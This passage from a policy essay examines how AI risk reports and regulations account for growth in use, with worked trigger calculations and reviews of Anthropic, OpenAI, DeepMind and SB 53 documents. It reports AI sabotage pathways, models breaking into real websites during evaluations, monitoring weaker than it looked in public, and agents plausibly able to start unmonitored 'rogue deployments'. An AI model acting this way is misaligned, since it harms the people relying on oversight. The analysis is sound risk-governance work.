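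|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Run lighter evaluations at trigger points, defined by, for example, time, computing power, user access or affordances | Whether any trigger depends on the amount of use |
| 3.4 | Estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk | Whether to use numbers; "moderate" is an acceptable score |
| 3.5 | Monitor the model's capabilities, tendencies, affordances and effects after release | Whether to count users, which is not among its 11 examples of methods |
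| 7.1 | Describe how people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it | Whether the description includes quantities |
| 7.2 | List foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would fail | Whether growth is one of them |
| 7.3 | Explain assumptions and uncertainties about use and integration | Whether to state an assumed scale |
| 7.6 | Update the report when something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk, such as a material change in use | How much growth is material |

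Affordances are what a model's setting allows it to do, such as using tools or controlling equipment. "User access" could mean the number of users or which groups of people may use the model.

An appendix to the Code lists the number of business users and end-users as a source of risk, including people who reach the model through another company's system. A recital adds that providers should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks. But the tiers that help decide whether a risk is acceptable depend on the model's capabilities, and adding risk estimates is optional.

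Measure 7.6 also requires an updated report at least every six months for a provider's most capable models. A model is exempt if its capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed. On the most natural reading, a model whose use had grown tenfold could be exempt, though the growth might still count as a material change in use and so require an update.

A provider can avoid arguments about whether growth in use is material by listing a level of use under Measure 7.2, for example 100 million conversations a month. Under Measure 7.6, a listed condition is a ground for updating the report when it occurs, so growth past that level would require an update.

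*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, shows how a developer might turn the Code into its own rules. The hypothetical developer runs lighter evaluations after each doubling of effective computing power, before it gives new teams access, before it gives the model new tools, and at several other points. None of these triggers depends on the number of outside users, but the developer also repeats the full assessment when the assumptions under which it accepted the risk change materially. Growth in use would therefore count as such a change if the developer had written down the scale of use it assumed, but might not otherwise.

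### Risk report cards for harms without a record

The invented company could count its agent's errors, but a developer estimating the risk of a disaster that has never happened has to work from the steps that could lead to it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) does this with methods that engineers developed for nuclear power and spaceflight.

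Assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances, and through the parts of society that it could harm. For each, they write scenarios that lead to harm and divide them into steps. A simple scenario might have the form:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

With invented values of 50%, 10% and 2% over a year, the result is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. The assessors then place the scenario in one of nine likelihood bands for a stated time frame and one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues use wide bands to avoid a false impression of precision.

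The results go onto a report card with the date, the assessors, the system's name and version, the level of access and the main assumptions. For each group of capabilities or other features, the card gives the highest risk level that any scenario reached. This keeps the worst scenario visible but doesn't show the combined risk. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 100, but the card would show the level for 1 in 1,000.

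The card can also fail to show growth in use, because each likelihood band spans at least a factor of ten. Use could grow fivefold without moving a scenario into a higher band. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider how many people a failure could affect and how often each step has an opportunity to occur, but the list of information that assessors must record about a system has no separate field for the amount of use. The card would be much more useful for a growing system if it stated the assumed amount of use and gave the risk levels at two larger amounts.

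### When the system changes

An estimate can also go out of date when the amount of use stays the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and other machines that act in the physical world, warns that a claim about a deployment "can lapse without an obvious failure". The causes it lists include new tasks, users, authority, models and sensors. It recommends targeted tests after a minor change, and a new evaluation of the whole system after a change to its core behaviour or to what it is allowed to do.

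It is hard to tell which changes to an AI agent are minor. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that even a small edit to an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour, and calls for assessing how each change affects reliability before it goes live.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when a provider releases a new version of the model behind an agent, the organisation must suspend the agent until it passes validation again. The organisation may not waive this rule for agents in the first two tiers. The rule is sensible for an agent that people can easily do without, but in a hospital whose staff can no longer do all the work by hand, the suspension could do more harm than the new model would. The hospital would do better to keep the old version running during the tests, if the provider still offers it.

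*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an organisation's existing records may not be enough to predict the effect of a change, because a changed agent can get into situations that the old one never encountered. In the paper's experiment, a log of 7,200 runs could not settle whether either of two proposed changes was acceptable, but rerunning selected cases under the new arrangement did. The customer-service company would have the same problem if it raised its €200 limit to €1,000, because its records contain no unapproved payments above €200.

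*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts reached no consensus on how often to redo an estimate. They generally agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt an update, and that a fixed schedule alone could mean too few updates when things change fast and unnecessary work when they don't. They also recommended recording each assumption with its evidence and the confidence in it, which would help a developer see which estimates a new fact affects. A fixed schedule is still worth keeping as a backup, because some changes will go unnoticed.

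### Setting a trigger for growth

A trigger for growth should go off early enough for the developer to act before the total becomes intolerable. Write T for the tolerable total per month, h for the harm per use, g for monthly growth in use, and m for the number of months the developer needs to react. The trigger is then

Trigger = T / (h × (1 + g)ᵐ)

The customer-service company could reach its figure of 4.3 million conversations as follows:

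1. Its staff can trace and compensate up to 900 affected customers a month, so it chooses 900 errors as the tolerable total.
2. It uses the upper end of the interval for its failure rate, 154 per million. Dividing 900 by 154 per million gives a ceiling of about 5.8 million conversations a month.
3. It needs three months to review the agent, fix what it finds and release the new version. Use is growing 10% a month, so it will grow by a factor of 1.1³, or about 1.33, in that time.
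4. Dividing 5.8 million by 1.33 gives about 4.4 million, which the company rounds down to 4.3 million.

Use would grow from 3 million to the trigger in just under four months and to the ceiling in about seven, which leaves the company the three months it needs.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If use grew 25% a month, it would almost double in three months. The trigger would be just under 3 million, so the review would already be due. A company whose growth varies should use the fastest rate it has seen recently, or find a way to react faster. If it could pause new sign-ups within a week, for example, it could set the trigger much closer to the ceiling.

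The trigger also depends on which failure rate is used. With the central estimate of 100 per million, it would be about 6.8 million conversations. If the true rate were 154 per million, the agent would already be making about 1,040 errors a month when the review began.

Better evidence can raise the trigger even if the agent does not improve. Suppose the company checks 800,000 conversations instead of 200,000 and finds 80 errors. The estimate is still 100 per million, but the upper end of the interval falls to about 125. The ceiling rises to about 7.2 million and the trigger to 5.4 million.

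A budget for failures can serve the same purpose, but only if it limits the total. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a budget in which each failure counts according to its severity. Using 80% of the budget triggers a warning, and exceeding it is a breach. But the budget applies to failures per 1,000 requests, so growth in use alone cannot use it up. The customer-service agent would have the same score with 300 errors in 3 million conversations as with 3,000 errors in 30 million. *CENTRY* instead gives a system's data, hardware and models separate budgets for the risk each contributes. Since it defines risk as expected harm over a period, growth in use would count against those budgets.

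Harms that don't depend on the number of conversations need their own triggers for updating the statement. For example, the risk of model theft needs review when a new copy of the weights is made, and the risk of sabotage by an agent needs review when the agent gets new access to a critical system.

### Objections to publishing the statement

Companies may object that their usage figures are commercially sensitive. They can publish a range instead, but it must be narrow enough to be informative. Readers can tell from "between 2.5 and 4 million conversations a month" that the customer-service agent is below its trigger of 4.3 million, which they couldn't tell from "between 1 and 10 million". Publishing only relative changes can still reveal how much use has grown. If the company reported that its rate fell to 40% of the old level and its total rose to 120%, anyone could divide 120 by 40 and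 find that use had tripled.

Confidential reporting is the other option. Under the Code, providers give the Commission's AI Office their full reports and may remove sensitive commercial information from public summaries. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also supported different levels of disclosure, with details going only to trusted technical bodies. The public then has to rely on a regulator it can't check, but the regulator could at least confirm publicly that use is below the trigger. The objection is also weaker for companies that already announce their user numbers when they are favorable.

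The totals at larger scales show what would happen if use reached 6 or 15 million conversations, so they don't depend on forecasting growth, which is hard. Readers can use whichever row turns out to apply. A change in who uses the system is a more serious problem, as with the medical assistant. If the agent's next 3 million conversations all came from business customers whose errors cost €500 each, the monthly loss would be €165,000 instead of the €30,000 in the statement. At least one scenario should therefore change the kind of use as well as the amount.

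Developers often can't see how other companies use their models. Under the Code, providers need only document what they know about how a model is integrated into other systems. The statement should likewise cover only known use and name the use it leaves out, as the customer-service company did with its resellers. The company's total of 300 errors is therefore an estimate for known use only.

The developer of a model that anyone can download has to consider the largest plausible scale of use before releasing it. If the developer later learns of a sudden rise in use, it can't recall the copies, so a review triggered by the rise would come too late to do much good.

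The hardest objection is that any number given for a catastrophic risk may be spurious. Participants in the workshop warned that a more detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. They also noted that many current models may give only lower bounds on the risk, because they cover only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. Such a model can help a developer compare safeguards, but it is poor evidence that a system is safe.

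Where the evidence supports an order of magnitude, the bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use are a reasonable compromise. Where it doesn't, the developer can describe in words what would raise the risk. An invented example:

> We have no reliable estimate of the chance that this model helps someone cause mass casualties. We judge the risk to be low as long as only customers whose identity we have checked can use its advanced biology functions, its weights stay in our three data centres, and outside testers know of no general way around its safeguards. The risk would rise substantially if any of these conditions failed, and much less if ordinary use grew.

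Two developers could mean very different things by "low." The conditions are more useful, because an outsider can check whether each one still holds. But a regulator that sets a numerical limit, such as 1 in 100,000 a year, can't compare this statement with that limit and would still have to ask for a band and the reasoning behind it.

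## Checking what published AI risk reports say about scale

To check whether a published risk report accounts for scale, a reader can ask how much use and what access the developer assumed in its risk estimate, how the risk changes when those change, what would make the developer redo the estimate, and whether an outsider could recompute the result. Anthropic is a good first example because it published three risk assessments between February and August 2026 and changed its ratings over that period.

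### Two cases in the February report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all the company's models, including those used only internally, and rates four threats. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated the risks from sabotage by AI and from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new types of such weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

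Sabotage here means an AI model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic writes that the likelihood of sabotage is "sensitive to model capabilities and usage patterns". It considers sabotage very unlikely if models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people review everything the models do, but "highly plausible" if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

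These cases address the second question, but without numbers. Capability and oversight both differ between them, so a reader cannot tell how much each one matters. Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, both with and without human operators, which put its use somewhere between the two cases. If the share of unsupervised work had doubled, nobody outside the company could have said whether the risk was still "very low".

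The report also describes the assumed scale in words. Anthropic used the model heavily for coding, data generation and other tasks. It expected substantial use by the public, major governments and technology companies, including other AI developers, but acknowledged knowing less about how outsiders use its models.

For each threat, Anthropic distinguishes "marginal" risk, the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems, from "absolute" risk, the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. In a hypothetical example, five developers each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a certain catastrophe. If one closed and its customers moved to the other four, the total would stay at about 0.5%. Each developer could therefore truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero while society faced a yearly risk of about 0.5%.

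Publishing both figures is good practice because it prevents that kind of evasion. But the absolute figure extends the estimate to other developers, not to greater use of each developer's models. If use of all five developers' models doubled, the 0.5% could change even though both figures were still defined the same way.

### A better-aligned model with a higher risk rating

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released, yet rated its overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

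Anthropic explains how both could be true. A model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds, so the company assesses the two separately. Better alignment makes attempts rarer, while greater capability makes them more likely to succeed. In an invented example, an old model attempts something harmful in 4 of every million tasks and succeeds in 1% of those attempts. A new model makes 2 attempts per million tasks and succeeds in 3% of them. The risk per task rises by half, from 0.04 to 0.06 successes per million tasks, even if people use the new model no more than the old one.

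Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to capability. Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than any earlier model, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity, which made it better at working around restrictions. It also worked more autonomously, so a change in integration may have contributed, but a single rating cannot show how much. The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, though it did not think these errors made a model of this capability significantly dangerous. The April assessment therefore supports the general point that better behaviour can come with higher risk, but it does not measure exposure.

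In the April assessment, Anthropic explained that it left out ways external use could lead to catastrophe because it had released Mythos Preview only to a small set of outside customers. The February report had listed eight pathways to harm. The April assessment lists six, omitting sabotage of research at other AI developers and sabotage of decisions in major governments.

Leaving them out is reasonable because Anthropic tells readers that the estimate depends on limited access. The phrase "small set" is a weak point because it describes the number of customers. Sabotage depends much more on what those customers let the model control, so one government ministry could matter more than a thousand small firms.

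### The August rating

Anthropic's next full report appeared on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment is, roughly, behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions or basic ethical standards.

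Anthropic raised the rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain of its arguments, not because it had counted additional use. It wrote that those arguments probably still supported "very low". Raising a rating because of uncertainty is defensible, but it means that readers can't treat the step from "very low" to "low" as an increase of a particular size. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the ratings have no strict definitions and says he would be inclined to call the risk "medium".

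#### Internal and external use

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes the two external pathways again. It claims that, for most of the kinds of misalignment it considers, external use is unlikely to lead to catastrophic harm compared with internal use, because outsiders probably use the models in question less, and more cautiously, than Anthropic's own staff do.

This argument rests on exposure and integration, and its direction is plausible because a model that helps build its successors has unusual opportunities to do lasting damage. But both reasons can stop being true. In an invented example, staff give a model 10 million autonomous tasks a month and outside customers give it 2 million, and each external task carries a fifth of the risk of an internal one. External use then adds only 4% as much risk as internal use. If external use grows tenfold and customers drop their precautions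 until the risk per task is the same, external use adds twice as much risk as internal use. Stating the volumes behind the comparison would let readers see how close it is to reversing.

#### More attempts, more chances to catch them

Another of Anthropic's arguments implies that scale can help. The company expects that a misaligned model would usually have to try several times before it did catastrophic harm, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If, for example, each attempt has an independent 5% chance of detection, a single attempt would probably go unnoticed, but monitoring would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60. Wider use would produce those 60 attempts sooner and so reveal the problem earlier.

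Anthropic rightly makes this argument only for harms that it could reverse, because catching the sixtieth attempt doesn't undo permanent damage from the tenth. The calculation also requires detections to be independent. If a monitor always misses one kind of attempt, 60 attempts of that kind are no easier to catch than one. Human review is also limited, since Anthropic's researchers manually read only about 50 records a week, after automatic filters remove most false alarms.

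Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice in time, and cites one of the company's own evaluations. In 141,006 runs, models had internet access that Anthropic had not intended, and in three known incidents they broke into real websites. Anthropic discovered this only through a large review of old records.

The example counts against the monitoring, but it also lets an outsider calculate a rate, which is rarely possible. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 230,000. The runs were cybersecurity tests, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

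### A safeguard gap reported with its exposure

The August report's most complete statement of exposure concerns a failure of Anthropic's automatic filters that block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the company's models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges in eleven months.

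Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, screen everything the contractors had written. The screening flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

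An outsider can use these numbers to estimate an upper limit on weapons misuse. People are a better unit than exchanges for this, since the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges. With no confirmed case among 50,000 people, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 6 in 100,000, so another 50,000 similar people could include up to 3 such misusers. If the screening caught only half of them, the limit would be 6 people.

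The red-teaming transcripts are the weaker part of the review. If the 30 that staff read came from the 378 flagged ones, the sample would have had a 5% chance of including no concerning transcripts even if about 35 of the 378 were concerning. Reading the other 348 would have removed this uncertainty with little effort.

Anthropic also corrected its previous report, from February, which had not considered these platforms as a source of risk even though the gap was already open. The company now rates the February risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "low" instead of "very low". The rating changed because the assessors had wrongly assumed that a safeguard covered all the traffic that mattered, not because the models had changed. Anthropic reasonably concludes that it probably has other gaps of this kind that it does not know about.

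Reporting the number of people affected is good practice, and more informative than any of the ratings. If a developer had reported only that "a filter was off for some contractors", that would have been true, but readers would not have known whether it meant 50 people or 50,000. To estimate the effect on total risk, they would also need to know how many people used the same models with the filters on.

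### A probability that depends on the number of attackers

The August report also breaks down the catastrophic risk from new types of biological weapons into three probabilities, which Mowshowitz quotes as ranges. Each potential attacker has a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt. An attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than Covid-19. If an attempt does, the chance that somebody uses the weapon or releases it by accident is 5% to 20% per decade.

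Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 per attacker, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. The totals that Mowshowitz reports are ten times as high, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Ten attackers would account for the difference. He asks how many attackers the calculation includes and how many attempts each can make. These are the right questions because the number of attackers is the exposure. With 20 attackers, the high end would be about 1 in 25.

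Anthropic also says that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If 1% means $200 billion, the high end of the range (0.2% a year) implies $40 billion a year, and the low end implies $100 million. The estimates seem to cover the whole risk of catastrophe, not only the part that Anthropic's models would add, so these sums are not the company's own residual risk. But they show how much expected damage Anthropic's "low" rating for biological risk can cover.

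Mowshowitz thinks several of the ranges are too low, particularly the chance of an accidental release. He can make that objection because Anthropic published the steps. A reader who disagrees with "5% to 20%" can substitute another number and see how the total changes, which isn't possible with a rating of "low".

### What prompts a new report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework behind these reports, requires a new report every three to six months. The data may be up to 30 days old at publication, so readers may be relying on seven-month-old information just before the next report appears. If use grows 10% a month, it nearly doubles in that time.

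The policy requires an extra analysis between scheduled reports if Anthropic publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or if an internal model is found to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Growth in the use of an existing model does not trigger an extra analysis, even if customers give the model ten times as much work with fewer approvals.

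The policy does account for use in other ways. Its threshold for misalignment applies to systems that are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a model can cross it because of what people let it do. The reports must also cover any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The policy gives no number for "highly relied on" or "large-scale", but a company that counts its own autonomous tasks could easily supply one.

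An older Anthropic report stated a different kind of limit, on which models its conclusion covered. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic considered internal and external use of two models, and argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope. A company could specify how much use an estimate covers in the same way.

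### What reviewers with more access found

The evaluation group METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, sometimes with access to material that the public versions leave out. For example, it received an unredacted version of the sabotage assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a review of the August misalignment rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's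 methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for agreement matters for scale. If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, the number of people using it makes little difference to the risk. Once a more capable model replaces it, all of the existing use can immediately add to the risk. Suppose a company runs 10 million autonomous tasks a month on a model that has no chance of causing a certain disaster, then replaces it with one that has a 1-in-10-million chance per task. The expected number of disasters rises from zero to one a month, with no growth in use. A rating based on limited capability therefore needs to be reassessed against the amount of use with each new model, even if use has been stable.

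Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded, from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a careful outsider who read only the public report would probably have been too optimistic. Anthropic did not redact the review, although it had the right to.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was a second review, and its reviewers had much more access. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation.

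The public can check very little here. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

That reason is serious for details about training methods, but less convincing for the quantities a scale estimate needs, such as the number of autonomous tasks per month or the share that a person approves. A rival would probably learn much less from those. Anthropic's policy has a good test for excessive redaction, which is whether a reader of the public version could "meaningfully assess whether they agree" with the conclusions. But a report that fails this test must get an external review only if it also covers a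 model that has crossed the threshold for automated research.

Anthropic also had an instance of its Mythos 5 model review a draft of the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, one of the model's criticisms was that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. A developer's own model is not an independent reviewer, but this review did identify a redaction that readers would want to know about.

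### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI provides better numbers for ordinary harms than Anthropic does for catastrophic ones. For example, applying GPT-5.5's 0.056% rate of harassment violations to the projected 36 billion ChatGPT messages a week gives about 20 million violations a week before safeguards. If messages doubled and the rate held, there would be about 40 million. OpenAI does not present the result this way, and the reservations about both the rate and the usage figure apply to these estimates.

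For severe harms, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The framework also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if they mean the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. Its examples are allowing customers to fine-tune the model and releasing the weights, but they don't include a rise in the number of users. Covering deployment changes is better than relying on capability thresholds alone, because both of the changes it lists let people do things with the same model that they couldn't do before.

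Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) also assesses models against capability thresholds. Several of these thresholds refer to additional expected harm at a severe scale, and that harm depends on how much a model is used. The evidence comes mostly from tests of what the model can do, but the framework doesn't specify an assumed amount of use. It calls for further assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Google reports its user numbers on earnings calls, but no one on those calls connects them to the thresholds.

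METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a joint pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators saw confidential information, including how each company used its models. They concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge. This conclusion concerns what was possible in one month and does not give a rate. But the study shows that competing companies will give usage data to the same outside body, which could then estimate risk at several scales without publishing any company's figures.

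### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sets stricter rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

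SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of a single incident, which must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. If a system made separate errors that cost a million people $2,000 each, the damage would total $2 billion and none of it would count. The definition suits a law about catastrophes, but it leaves out the ordinary errors that accumulate as use grows.

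Developers must list a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, but they don't have to disclose the number of users, the amount of autonomous work or how the risk changes with either. Large developers must review their risk assessments and safeguards before they use a model extensively inside the company, and they must send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. They must also describe the criteria that trigger an update of their framework. A developer could include growth in use among those criteria, but the law doesn't require this.

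Anthropic says in its February report that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and handles the statutory definition in separate compliance documents. A "low" rating in a risk report therefore may not refer to the 50 casualties or the $1 billion in the law.

### The documents compared

| Document | Assumed scale and access | How risk changes with use | What prompts a new assessment | Can an outsider recompute it? |
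|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Heavy internal and wide external use, in words | Two contrasting cases, in words | A report every 3 to 6 months; a much more capable or riskier model | No |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Heavy internal use; a small set of outside customers | Similar cases; external pathways left out while access is limited | A section of the report lists observations that could change the rating | No |
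| Anthropic, August 2026 | Internal use compared with external use | External use judged less risky | Same schedule and triggers as in February | Partly, for the contractor gap and new biological weapons |
| OpenAI | Representative conversations for some ordinary harms; capability levels for severe ones | Readers can multiply published rates by use | New capabilities or a significant change in deployment | Partly, for ordinary harms |
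| Google DeepMind | Capability thresholds without an amount of use | Not specified | New capabilities or materially better performance | No |
| SB 53 | Intended uses and restrictions | Not required | A new or substantially modified model | Not required |

No major developer appears to publish the total risk of a catastrophe at several scales of use. For lesser harms, the closest example is a calculation by Sharma and colleagues, which covers only one hypothetical scale, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

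For misalignment, Anthropic could start by publishing the number of autonomous tasks its models perform internally each month, the share that monitoring covers, and the number of confirmed harmful attempts. It could then show how many attempts to expect at two and ten times the present use, and how many of them the reviewers could read. This would not require estimating the probability of a catastrophe.
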